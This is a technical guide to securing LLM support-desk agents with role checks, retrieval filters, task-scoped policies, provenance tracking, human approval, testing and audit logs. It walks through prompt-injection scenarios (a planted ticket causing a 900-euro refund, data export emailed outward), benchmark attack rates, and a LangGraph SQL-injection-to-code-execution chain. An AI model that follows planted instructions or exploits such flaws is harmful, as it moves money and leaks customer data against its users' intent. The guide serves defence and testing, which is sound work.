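A query engine is a LlamaIndex object that retrieves documents and has a model write an answer from them. A developer can give an agent one as a tool, but permission to use the tool doesn't limit which documents it searches. Suppose the shop adds internal articles to its help pages, including one for managers on how to recognise refund fraud. Every role may run `search_help`, so a trainee could ask about refund fraud and get an answer based on that article.

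The search needs its own filter. In this version, each article has a `reader` label that names the most junior role allowed to read it:

```python
from llama_index.core.vector_stores import (
    FilterOperator, MetadataFilter, MetadataFilters,
)

# inside desk_tools
async def search_help(query: str) -> str:
    """Search the shop's help articles."""
    readable = sorted(with_juniors(roles_now(user)))
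    engine = help_index.as_query_engine(filters=MetadataFilters(filters=[
        MetadataFilter(key="reader", operator=FilterOperator.IN,
                       value=readable),
    ]))
    return str(await engine.aquery(query))
```

For a trainee, `readable` contains only `viewer`. The filter runs before the model writes its answer, so the text of the fraud article never enters the prompt.

The filter lists the labels a worker may read, for the same reason that the permission matrix is an allowlist. According to LlamaIndex's change log, a "not equal" filter in the core package also matches documents that lack the label since version 0.14.23. With the rule "`reader` is not `manager`", anyone could read an internal article that nobody had labelled. External vector databases apply their own filtering rules, so the shop should test how its database handles an unlabelled article.

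Labels work for rules based on roles, but some rules depend on the individual document. Auth0 describes a demonstration in which employees ask about their own pay and managers ask about their whole team's. The application takes the user's ID from the login token, queries the policy engine for the payslips that user may view, and retrieves only those. A wrapper called `FGARetriever` then checks every retrieved payslip again before the model receives it.

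Auth0 acknowledges that the second check is redundant in the demonstration. It becomes useful if a developer later replaces the document source and forgets the first check. A developer can still forget authorization by passing the plain retriever to the next step, so Auth0 goes too far in claiming that this design makes that impossible.

Checking only after retrieval is safe but can make answers worse. If a search returns the ten closest documents and a worker is allowed to read one document in ten, one will remain on average. Filtering first avoids this, but the labels in the index may be out of date. Using both gives complete results and catches recent changes. Cerbos says its policy engine can translate its rules into metadata filters, so the shop would not have to write the same rule twice.

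The application must supply the part of the metadata filter that depends on the user. LlamaIndex's `VectorIndexAutoRetriever` has the model write metadata filters based on the question. These filters can make a search more precise, but they can't restrict access.

### What each framework supplies

| Task | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
| - | - | - |
| Check every tool call in one place | `wrap_tool_call` middleware | Developer wraps each function or overrides an internal method |
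| Stop a hidden tool that the model names | Needs a call-time check | Automatic with a separate tool list for each user |
| Keep identity away from the model | Runtime context | Developer uses a closure |
| Report a refusal to the model | Developer returns a `ToolMessage` | Automatic when the check raises an exception |
| Pause for approval | Ready-made middleware | Developer adds a wait to the tool |
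| Verify the approver | Developer | Developer |
| Define roles and limits | Developer | Developer |
| Decide which documents a user may read | Developer | Developer, with metadata filters |

LangChain makes a central check easier, which matters most when many people add tools. In LlamaIndex, an automated test should confirm that every tool in every agent came from `guarded`.

A team that uses both frameworks should keep its most important checks inside the functions. LlamaIndex can convert a `FunctionTool` into a LangChain tool, but the conversion passes on the function without its callback or `partial_params`. The converted tool still runs any check inside the function but loses anything the team built on a callback or an overridden `_call_tool`.

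## Attacks that stay within a role, and what limits them

Suppose ticket 4851 contains a planted paragraph asking for a full refund on order 7902, a 900-euro espresso machine that the customer has kept. A manager, whose `manager` role is still active from an earlier task, asks the general agent to summarise the morning's tickets. If the model follows the planted paragraph, it requests a 900-euro refund, and the permission check allows the call because managers may refund up to 1,000 euros. The cap at the order's price doesn't block the refund either, since the machine cost 900 euros.

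The permission matrix is correct, because managers need to make refunds of this size. But the check uses only the manager's role, the tool and the amount, not her request. The missing condition, which *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls `Permitted_U`, is that the user's request *U* authorises the call. Whether it does depends on the request and on what the agent has legitimately learned so far. No program can compute this exactly, because people write requests in ordinary language and leave things out. The available remedies replace the condition with one a program can check.

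How well they work depends on how much the request reveals. Suppose the manager types one of these:

- "Summarise the morning's tickets." She wants no refund at all.
- "Refund the 40 euros of shipping on order 7902." She wants a refund, but a much smaller one.
- "Sort out ticket 4851." She has left the decision to the agent.

A role check allows the 900-euro refund in all three cases.

### Two permitted tools that do harm together

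Managers are allowed to run both `export_customers` and `send_email`. Suppose the developers change the export to return a download link. A planted instruction could then make the agent export the customer list and email the link to an outside address, and both calls would pass the role check. Isolating the agent's code wouldn't help much because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits outgoing mail also permits a plausible email containing sensitive data.

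The best fix is to require a staff login to open the link, so that an outsider who receives it can't use it. The shop could also move the export to a separate agent that has no tool for sending text out. If managers need both tools in one conversation, the check has to depend on what the agent did earlier.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source access-control system that supports such rules. A small client intercepts each tool call and sends it to a control server, along with the user's role and session. A policy on the server allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review, and can base that decision on the call's arguments, the target address and the session's history. The system has an adapter for LangChain. Luo and colleagues report no attack or task success rates, so a team would have to measure both itself.

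The shop needs only one such rule, which it can write in Python:

```python
OUTWARD = {"send_email", "reply_ticket"}

def sequence_allowed(tool, args, earlier_tools):
    if "export_customers" in earlier_tools and tool in OUTWARD:
        return tool == "send_email" and args.get("to") in STAFF_ADDRESSES
    return True
```

`earlier_tools` comes from the application's own record of the conversation. The function compares the whole address because checking only that the string ends with the shop's domain could accept a field containing two addresses. The rule also covers `reply_ticket`, which could send the same link to a customer. The rule doesn't carry over to a new conversation, where the exported file still exists, so the link must still require a login.

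### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Most published tests of the other remedies use the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, the attacker's instruction is in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task.

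Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark produces three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
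- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

One simple defence in the original study had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside data. With GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. These cases are most like the manager's refund, where the tool is legitimate and only its use is wrong.

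Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that AgentDojo didn't yet test. If a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can plant instructions for the model to wait until a task makes the right tool available. A manager who works through tickets all morning in the same chat creates that opportunity, so the support desk should start a new conversation for each task.

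### Policies narrowed to the task

Progent restricts arguments as well as tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each request before the agent reads anything from outside. For the 40-euro shipping refund, the policy might contain these rules, in a simplified form of the paper's notation:

```text
allow read_ticket   when ticket_id == "4851"
allow issue_refund  when order_id == "7902" and amount <= 40
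```

Ordinary code compares each tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The planted refund fails because 900 is more than 40. If the manager asks only for a summary, the policy shouldn't contain `issue_refund`.

An agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so Progent can update the policy after a tool call. A model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing the tool's result. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A hostile ticket can influence this proposal, so Progent passes it to an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether the new policy *P′* satisfies

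```text
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent applies a narrower policy automatically, but a broader one needs approval. For example, raising the refund limit from 40 to 900 euros needs approval because it would allow a 900-euro refund that the old policy blocked. Planted text can therefore cause a request for more permissions but can't grant them by itself.

It is harder to write a policy for the request "Sort out ticket 4851". A refund is a reasonable way to settle a complaint, so the model may allow `issue_refund` in the first policy without a useful limit. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

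Progent comes with LangChain middleware and accepts both task-specific policies and generic policies that apply to every task. It checks the generic policies first, and if one explicitly allows a call, it skips the task's own policy. An organization that copied its role permissions into generic "allow" rules would therefore turn off the task-specific restrictions for every tool in those rules. Keeping the role check in separate middleware is safer, because a call then has to pass both checks.

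The shop can also narrow permissions without a model, by putting buttons for common tasks beside the chat window:

```python
TASK_TOOLS = {
    "summarise": {"search_help", "read_ticket"},
    "answer": {"search_help", "read_ticket", "read_customer", "reply_ticket"},
    "refund": {"read_ticket", "read_customer", "issue_refund"},
}

def allowed_for_task(active_roles, agent, task, tool):
    return (allowed(active_roles, agent, tool)
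            and tool in TASK_TOOLS.get(task, set()))
```

The application sets `task` from the button the manager presses, so neither the model nor a ticket can change it. For a refund, she also enters the order and the maximum amount in a form, and `issue_refund` enforces both. These checks block the planted refund when she presses "summarise" or enters a maximum of 40 euros. Staff lose some of the freedom of a chat window, though probably not much if most of their requests fall into a few types.

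### Tracking where data came from

Other designs prevent outside text from reaching the model that chooses the tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design that shares its first author with AgentDojo, does this with two models. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, explain that a privileged model plans the work from the user's request, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. For "Sort out ticket 4851", a simplified version might look like this:

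```python
ticket = read_ticket("4851")
claim = reader(ticket, "Order number and refund wanted")  # has no tools
if claim.amount > 0:
    issue_refund(claim.order_id, claim.amount)
```

CaMeL also tracks the origin of each value. `claim.amount` came from a customer's ticket, so a policy can block its use as a refund amount and require a figure from the shop's order records instead. For the summary, the planning model would write a program with no refund step, and text in the ticket couldn't add one because the planning model never reads the ticket.

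*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python for these plans. Types can change while the program runs, and errors can change which code runs next, so it is hard to prove in advance where data will go.

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), by Kim and colleagues, uses a similar split. A trusted agent has all the tools but receives placeholders such as `#DATA0` instead of untrusted text. When it needs something from the text, it sends a question to an untrusted agent, which by default has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder. PFI restores the real value when the trusted agent passes a placeholder to a tool or the untrusted agent, or includes one in its final answer.

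If the manager asks for the refund that ticket 4851 requests, the trusted agent calls `issue_refund` with placeholders for the order and the amount. PFI detects the untrusted values before they enter the privileged tool and prompts her for approval. She can see that both values came from the ticket, and can refuse. If she asks for the summary, the trusted agent never reads the planted paragraph, so it has no reason to request a refund. By default, PFI still prompts her before showing the summary, because it also treats the final answer as a privileged use of untrusted data.

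These designs depend on correct labels. Customers type their own names and delivery notes, so an attacker could put an instruction in either field. The shop would therefore have to label individual fields or treat the whole customer record as untrusted, even though the record comes from its own database.

A value can also lose its label when an agent saves it and reads it back. Under SARA, the defence in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, if an order number first appeared in a planted instruction, finding it later in the agent's history doesn't count as evidence that the user authorised it. But SARA clears its record of where values came from when the task ends. If the agent copied the number into a customer's notes on Monday, then on Tuesday SARA wouldn't connect it with the ticket unless the shop had also stored the number's origin.

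### Policies over resources and attributes

AC4A, a framework by Sharma and Grossman, pairs an action with a set of resources. It subtracts what the user has granted from what a call needs and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if a call reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted only January, AC4A blocks the call because the first half of February remains.

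For the shipping refund, the manager could grant the refund action on `Order(7902)::Refund(0-40)`. The planted request would need `Refund(900)`, which the grant doesn't cover. If she granted refunds on the whole order, the 900-euro refund would go through. Sharma and Grossman say that AC4A can't ensure that an agent performs the correct action, only that it stays within its permissions. They demonstrate it with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, not with AgentDojo.

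MetaPermit, by Ma and colleagues, compares each call with the user's request. A language model answers five questions about the call by choosing from fixed values, and an ordered list of written rules turns the answers into a decision. The rules deny any combination they don't mention. For the planted 900-euro refund, correct answers would probably be these:

| Question | "Summarise the tickets" | "Refund 40 euros" | "Sort out ticket 4851" |
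| - | - | - | - |
| Does the user want an action? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear | Clear | Ambiguous |
| How risky is the action? | High | High | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Misaligned | Direct | Supporting |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned or misaligned |
| Decision | Denied | Denied | Denied until the manager clarifies |

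MetaPermit is the only one of these designs with a general rule for the third request. When the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high, it denies the call and tells the agent to ask the user what she wants. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so a ticket can't affect those answers.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note from an attacker named Eve tells the agent to pay Eve instead. A rule about the payment tool can't distinguish the two payments unless somebody lists Bob as a payee in advance. MetaPermit denies the payment to Eve because Alice never mentioned her, and returns the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob.

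### Comparing the test results

The table shows the main results, with the figure for the agent without the defence first in each pair. Ma and colleagues ran the test in the last row to compare CaMeL with MetaPermit.

| Defence | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Extra cost |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | A model call for the first policy and one or two after each tool call |
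| PFI | GPT-4o | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% | 91% more tokens, 63% more time |
| MetaPermit | Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% | A model call before each tool call |
| CaMeL | Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.5% | 62.4% → 42.2% | A token overhead of 2.8×, from CaMeL's original test |

Only the last two rows are comparable with each other. The rate without a defence ranges from 26.5% to 81.4%, which shows how much the tests differ:

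- Kim and colleagues count the share of the 97 user tasks that an attack affected, instead of pairs of tasks and attacks. They rewrote some tasks and added attacks that supply false information. They also count an attack as stopped whenever PFI warns the user.
- Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that persuade the agent to prefer another hotel. These attacks need no extra permissions, so Progent's 1.0% says nothing about them.
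- Ma and colleagues used a later AgentDojo release with 949 pairs, which is consistent with the figure of over 900 in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They added 560 pairs from AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks, and tried each pair with five wordings of the attack.

Even the comparison between MetaPermit and CaMeL needs caution, because MetaPermit's developers ran it. They report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its original AgentDojo test, with near-zero attack success. CaMeL's lower score in their comparison comes partly from the harder AgentDyn tasks, and perhaps also from open-weight models that write its programs badly.

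Shi and colleagues also tested parts of Progent separately. The first policy, without later updates, cut attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a policy written before the agent had read anything hostile. On a second benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In LangChain, attack success fell to around 1%.

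Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks, reducing attack success with Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. But the benefit shrinks as models improve, while the loss of completed tasks may not. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 2.85% without a defence. MetaPermit reduced it to 0.08%, and their review of the remaining cases found that no malicious call had run, but task completion fell from 62.8% to 53.9%.

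A shop might reasonably decline that trade-off for tools that only read data. For refunds, the 2.85% is limited reassurance because the five attack wordings date from 2024 and an attacker can write new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that fixed attacks are a poor test of a defence, since it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack.

### Lost usefulness, policy writing and fallible models

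The most serious practical objection to these defences is that they stop agents from doing their jobs. In the three AgentDyn settings, an undefended agent using Qwen3-235B completed between 45% and 69% of tasks under attack. With MetaPermit it completed between 9% and 19%, and with CaMeL none. AgentDyn includes outside instructions that the agent should follow, as support tickets do. For example, staff usually want the agent to act when a customer writes "please send the replacement to my office".

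On more predictable work, such as AgentDojo's four original settings, MetaPermit reduced MiniMax-M2.7's task completion by less than three percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that about three quarters of the tasks lost under PFI failed because the model misused placeholders or wrote poor queries, which better prompts or training might fix. The shop can also limit such losses by applying a strict check only to calls that pay, send or delete, so that an agent that can't issue a refund can still read the ticket and prepare a draft for the manager.

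Someone also has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues argue that fixed policies can't anticipate every request. AC4A needs a function for each application that correctly identifies what every call accesses. Progent avoids this work by having a model write the rules for each task, and MetaPermit uses the same short list of rules for every task. The amount of work depends on how many tools the agent has and how varied its tasks are. With eight tools and a few common tasks, the shop can write its policies by hand in an afternoon. A general assistant with hundreds of tools probably needs a model's help.

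The model that provides this help can make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that hostile text returned by a tool may lead Progent to loosen its policy during an update. The solver partly addresses this by identifying every update that expands permissions. But it can't determine whether the extra permission is appropriate, and it doesn't check whether the initial policy was too broad.

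MetaPermit's answers vary even when nobody is attacking. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorization queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same decision all 20 times for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. An agent that repeats a refused call might therefore get it approved. The shop should store each refusal and return it again if the agent repeats the call during the same task.

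Ma and colleagues also tested MetaPermit's check by itself. They submitted 95 malicious calls, with injected text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to give. MetaPermit allowed none of them. If the 95 calls were a random sample of possible attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Real attackers choose their attacks, so the true rate could be higher.

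The shop can tolerate such errors if a model's judgment can only remove permissions. With the role check as a separate layer, the calls that can run are

```text
perms(session) ∩ perms(agent) ∩ perms(task)
```

A mistake in the last set may block a legitimate refund or fail to stop a planted one, but it can't let a trainee issue refunds. AC4A gives up this protection in an automatic mode called YOLO, where a model works out which permission the agent lacked and grants it without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

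### When a person should approve the call

Human approval is the most direct way to find out whether the manager wanted the refund. It makes sense for actions that are hard to undo and whose target or amount may come from outside text. At the support desk, these are refunds above a small amount, emails to addresses that aren't in the shop's records, and customer exports. Reading a ticket or searching the help articles doesn't need approval, and asking for it would mostly teach managers to click "yes" without checking.

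The approver needs enough information to notice that something is wrong. PFI's warnings include the untrusted value, where it came from and which tool argument it is about to enter. For the 900-euro refund, the shop's approval page could show:

```text
Action           Refund 900.00 euros on order 7902
Order            Paid 900.00 euros, delivered, not returned
Worker's request "Summarise the morning's tickets"
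Order and amount From ticket 4851, written by the customer
```

The third line reveals the attack, because summarising tickets does not require issuing a refund. If the page showed only the action, it would look like any other refund. For an email, the approver should see the full text, the address and the real destination of every link.

The application should fill in this page from the tool call, the order records and the worker's original message. If the model wrote an explanation, the ticket could influence that too, and the model might write something convincing but false, such as "Customer returned the machine, refund due". The code for both frameworks requires approval from a manager other than the worker who made the request, so the approver may know nothing about the ticket and depends on what the page shows.

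There is little evidence on how carefully people would read these requests. Kim and colleagues report that PFI asked 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that asked before every tool call. A manager who gave an agent 60 such tasks a day would still get about 89 questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to decide, or approve blindly for convenience, but they didn't measure how often this happens. PFI's attack success rate of 0% therefore depends on the assumption that users refuse every attack they are warned about.

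When Shi and colleagues simulated an approver who accepted every expansion of the policy, attack success was 1.0%. It fell to 0% with a simulated approver who reviewed everything and rejected suspicious permissions. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show where a busy manager would fall between the two. Approval provided only a small part of Progent's protection on AgentDojo. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which leaves people more time to review each one.

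PFI depends more on its user. If she approves a warning without reading it, PFI still keeps most planted instructions away from the trusted agent, but false information can directly affect a refund. In Kim and colleagues' tests, attacks using false information succeeded on 45% of tasks when GPT-4o had no defence. PFI's "Trust Always" option also stores the user's answer and applies it to later data from the same origin. A manager who chose it for customer tickets to stop the interruptions could turn off the warning for every later ticket, including an attacker's.

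A shop that gets too many approval requests should therefore reduce the number of risky calls before it weakens the approvals. Task buttons prevent most unwanted refund requests from reaching a manager. To catch the rest, the shop can hold refunds until the evening and show each worker a list of what the agent has queued in her name. A worker who asked only for summaries would see a 900-euro refund on her list and could cancel it before the money leaves.

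## Testing and auditing the finished system

The support desk now has a permission matrix, refund limits, an open-ticket rule and an approval page, with the code spread over several files. Developers can test almost all of this code without a real language model. They should run these tests first because they are fast and give the same result every time. Tests with the real model and planted tickets come afterwards and measure something different.

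### Tests with a stub model

The tester replaces the language model with a stub, a simple stand-in that returns whatever tool call the tester has written. This simulates a planted ticket that has completely taken over the model. Testing each of the eight tools with each of the three roles takes 24 calls. With the general agent, 14 of these calls must run and the shop's code must refuse the other 10.

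LangChain's `GenericFakeChatModel` returns prepared messages in order, so the test is short:

```python
import pytest
from langchain.messages import AIMessage
from langchain_core.language_models.fake_chat_models import (
    GenericFakeChatModel,
)

class StubModel(GenericFakeChatModel):
    def bind_tools(self, tools, **kwargs):
        return self            # ignores the filtered tool list

SUPPORT = {"search_help", "read_ticket", "reply_ticket",
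           "read_customer", "issue_refund"}
MAY_RUN = {                    # typed by hand from the approved matrix
    "viewer": {"search_help", "read_ticket"},
    "support": SUPPORT,
    "manager": SUPPORT | {"send_email", "export_customers"},
}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("role", list(MAY_RUN))
@pytest.mark.parametrize("tool", list(VALID_ARGS))
def test_pair(desk, role, tool):
    call = {"name": tool, "args": VALID_ARGS[tool], "id": "call_1"}
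    model = StubModel(messages=iter([
        AIMessage(content="", tool_calls=[call]),
        AIMessage(content="Done."),
    ]))
    desk.run(model, role)
    assert desk.effects == ({tool} if tool in MAY_RUN[role] else set())
```

`VALID_ARGS` holds acceptable arguments for each of the eight tools, including a refund of 40 euros. `desk` stands for test code that builds the production agent around the stub and connects it to fake back ends. These record every read, message and payment. The test code also answers approval requests as a second manager, because a paused export would otherwise look like a refused one.

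The tester types `MAY_RUN` by hand because a table computed with `allowed` would repeat any mistakes in the policy, and the test would still pass.

Removing `refuse_forbidden` once and rerunning all 24 tests shows whether they test that check. Nine of the ten refusal tests should fail, because LangChain still runs tools that the filter has hidden. The tenth, which covers the trainee's refund, should still pass because `refund_limit` returns zero for viewers.

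In LlamaIndex, the same ten refusals mostly test the tool list, because forbidden tools are left out of it. To test `guarded` itself, the tester builds a manager's seven tools, removes her role from the fake staff database, and calls each tool directly. All seven calls must raise an error.

The remaining stub tests cover cases that the matrix doesn't show:

| Case | What the tester does | Correct result |
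| - | - | - |
| Refund limits | Requests 100.00 and 100.01 euros as support, then 1,000.00 and 1,000.01 as manager, on separate expensive orders | Only the round amounts reach the payment provider |
| Invalid amounts | Requests 0, −5 and NaN | No payment |
| Simultaneous refunds | Requests two refunds of 100 euros when the worker has 100 left for the day | Exactly one payment |
| Another customer's record | Adds a different `customer_id` to `read_customer` | An error, or the open ticket's own customer |
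| Another worker's conversation | Sends her thread ID from a colleague's login | The application refuses it |
| Missing identity | Starts a run without a context | No tool runs |
| Unknown role | Makes the staff database return `suport` | No tool runs |
| New tool | Registers `apply_discount` but leaves it out of the policy | The check refuses all three roles |
| Revoked role | Removes the role between two calls to `read_customer` | The first call runs and the second doesn't |
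| Self-approval | Approves a paused refund as the worker who asked for it | The refund stays paused |

A tester has to attempt the forbidden action, since code that looks correct may still allow it. On LangChain's Agent Server, for example, a developer can write a rule that applies only to creating threads. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Sdk package* (2026), affected versions ignored that restriction and applied the rule to every action on threads. A rule that let any worker create a thread could therefore also let them open a colleague's, yet a reviewer reading the rule would probably have approved it.

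The names of the test accounts matter too, because some leaks between users appear only when one name begins with another. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Postgres package* (2026) explains that LangGraph's Postgres and SQLite stores, which hold long-term memory, searched for a user's items by the opening characters of a name. A search for `worker-1` could also return the items of `worker-17`, a leak that tests with accounts named Alice and Bob would not have found. According to NixOS, no crafted input was necessary, and version 3.1.1 of both packages fixes the problem.

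The tester should also send a JSON object where the application expects a thread ID. In versions of LangGraph's JavaScript package for MongoDB up to 1.3.0, an object containing a database operator could bypass the thread restriction and expose other saved conversations, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48121*.

### Tests with the real model

The stub tests show that a trainee's agent can't issue a refund, whatever tool calls the model outputs. Running the real model a thousand times in a trainee's session would add nothing to this result. Those runs take time and money, so they should focus on support staff and managers, whose roles permit harmful calls.

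The tester needs a copy of the shop with invented customers, a fake payment provider and a mail server that delivers nothing. The tester plants the attack text wherever outsiders can write, including tickets, delivery notes and customer names, then asks the agent for ordinary things, such as a summary of the morning's tickets. Some runs should contain no attack, to check that the agent still does its job.

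Testers should judge success by the state of the back end, because the agent's answer may not match what its tool calls did. The answer can be "I can't do that" after an earlier call has already paid the refund, and the agent in Pedro and colleagues' experiments changed an email address without mentioning it in its answer. An answer can also report a refund that the access check blocked. As in AgentDojo, ordinary code should therefore compare payments, sent messages and database rows before and after each run.

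Leaking data doesn't change any rows in the database, so the tester can give one invented customer a unique address and search every outgoing message for it. The tester can find evidence of a harmful read in the log of calls to the customer database.

It helps to count the model's harmful requests separately from their effects. If 200 runs produce 30 harmful requests and none takes effect, the checks stopped all 30. If the runs produce no harmful requests, they didn't test the checks, and either the model resisted the attacks or the attacks were poor. Running the same tickets against an older, weaker model can help show which.

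### What zero successful attacks means

Suppose 200 attempts cause no harm. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

```text
(1 − p)^200 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149
```

The true rate could therefore still be about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of test attempts gives nearly the same bound. At a 1.5% rate, an attacker who opens 100 tickets has a 78% chance of at least one success.

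| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
| - | - | - |
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The calculation assumes independent attempts, but repeating 10 tickets 20 times each doesn't produce 200 independent attempts. If the model responds to each ticket the same way every time, the tester has only 10 results, and the upper bound is 26%.

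An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem for the calculation. The bound applies to attacks drawn at random from the tester's own collection, but an attacker studies each failure and changes the wording. After 129 failed attempts, Quarkslab's testers would have calculated an upper bound of 2.3%, just before they found a leak.

Someone should therefore spend a day or two trying to break the agent, with full knowledge of its prompt and tools, and report the success rate of the best attack they find as well as the average. The fixed set of tickets is still useful for comparing versions, and the team should rerun it whenever the model or the prompt changes. But zero successes in 200 attempts does not justify raising a refund limit or removing an approval.

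### The audit record

Once the system is live, an investigator has to be able to reconstruct why a call ran. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using authorization decisions, validation failures and call rates to detect problems, which requires the application to record them. When ticket 4830 leads a trainee's agent to request a refund, the shop's record could look like this:

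```json
{"time": "2026-11-24T09:14:07Z", "run": "run-5521", "call": "call_1",
 "user": "worker-23", "agent": "general", "active_roles": ["viewer"],
 "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "7804", "amount": 380},
 "decision": "refused", "reason": "role",
 "policy_version": "a41c9e2", "approver": null}
```

The roles are those active at the time of the call, and the approver's name comes from their verified login. The policy version can be the ID of the commit that last changed the policy file, so that a reviewer can rerun the decision under the rules in force at the time.

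The refund function also refuses calls, for example when an amount is over the limit, so it needs to write to the log too. For tools that pay, send or delete, the application should log the decision before the function runs, log the outcome afterwards, and refuse the call if it can't write to the log. The agent's credential should be able to add records but not change or delete them.

Logging arguments needs care because the model writes them, and planted text could lead it to copy a password or a customer's address into a search query. It is safer to list the arguments to keep for each tool and drop the rest than to rely on a program that removes anything resembling a secret, because the program will miss some. For `send_email`, the shop might keep the recipient and a keyed hash of the message, a short code computed from the text and a secret key. An investigator who obtains a suspicious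 email can compute its hash and confirm whether the agent sent it, and the log doesn't have to store the text of any email.

### Patterns in the log

Some patterns suggest that a call never went through a check, and others that somebody is attacking the agent.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
| - | - |
| The payment provider lists a refund for which the log has no "allowed" record | Missing check: some code reaches the function by another route |
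| The log allows a call that the matrix forbids | Missing or outdated rule |
| Records have no user, or one account makes every worker's calls | Identity doesn't reach the check |
| The model requests a tool that the filter had hidden | Attack, or a role change during the conversation |
| Several workers' agents request the same order or address after reading one ticket | Attack through that ticket |
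| Many refunds fall just below the 50-euro approval threshold | Attack, or fraud by a worker |
| One worker's agent keeps reaching the hourly limit on customer records | Someone is copying the customer list |

Comparing the log with the payment provider's records is the most valuable test and needs no security expertise. If the provider reports 214 refunds for a day and the log has 211, three refunds bypassed the access check or the log. The shop can run the same comparison for sent emails and deleted customer records.

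A tool with no refusals in six months may have users who never attempted a forbidden call, or it may have no access check. The log looks the same in either case, but the stub tests show whether the check exists.

AWS also suggests alarms on authorization failures. New trainees will set these off by asking for refunds in good faith, so the threshold should be based on the usual number of failures. The alarms miss attacks that stay within a role's permissions, because every request is logged as "allowed". To find these attacks, someone should regularly compare a sample of large refunds with the workers' original requests.

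### The LangGraph flaws that Check Point disclosed

All these checks run on top of LangChain and LangGraph, and a flaw in that code can let an attacker bypass them. LangGraph's checkpointers had several such flaws. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, a report for the security company Check Point, describes how two of them combine:

1. An application lets users search their past conversations by passing a filter from the browser to `get_state_history()`.
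2. The SQLite checkpointer inserts the filter's key directly into an SQL query (CVE-2025-67644). A crafted key makes the query return a fake saved step that the attacker has written.
3. LangGraph rebuilds Python objects from that step (CVE-2026-28277). The fake data specifies a module, a function and an argument, and LangGraph calls that function. The attacker can thus run any command on the server.

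The attack works only on self-hosted applications that use the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the filter. The Redis checkpointer had a similar injection flaw under the same conditions (CVE-2026-27022). LangChain's hosting service uses PostgreSQL, so the attack doesn't affect it. The support desk has no search feature for past conversations, but a developer could add one in an afternoon without thinking of it as a security change.

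LangChain fixed the SQL injection in December 2025, six months before Porat's report, with `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1. It fixed the object-rebuilding flaw in March 2026 with `langgraph` 1.0.10. For the Redis flaw, The Hacker News (2026) gives 1.0.1 as the fixed version, but Porat and OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* give 1.0.2. According to OSV, the flaw is in the JavaScript package.

LangChain's maintainers considered CVE-2026-28277 much less serious than Check Point did. Their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), says that an attacker must first be able to change saved data, which usually means a serious breach has already happened. It adds that the maintainers knew of no practical attack on existing deployments. Their assessment is reasonable for a team that had installed the December fix, but on older versions an attacker could use the SQL injection to supply the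 fake data without any write access.

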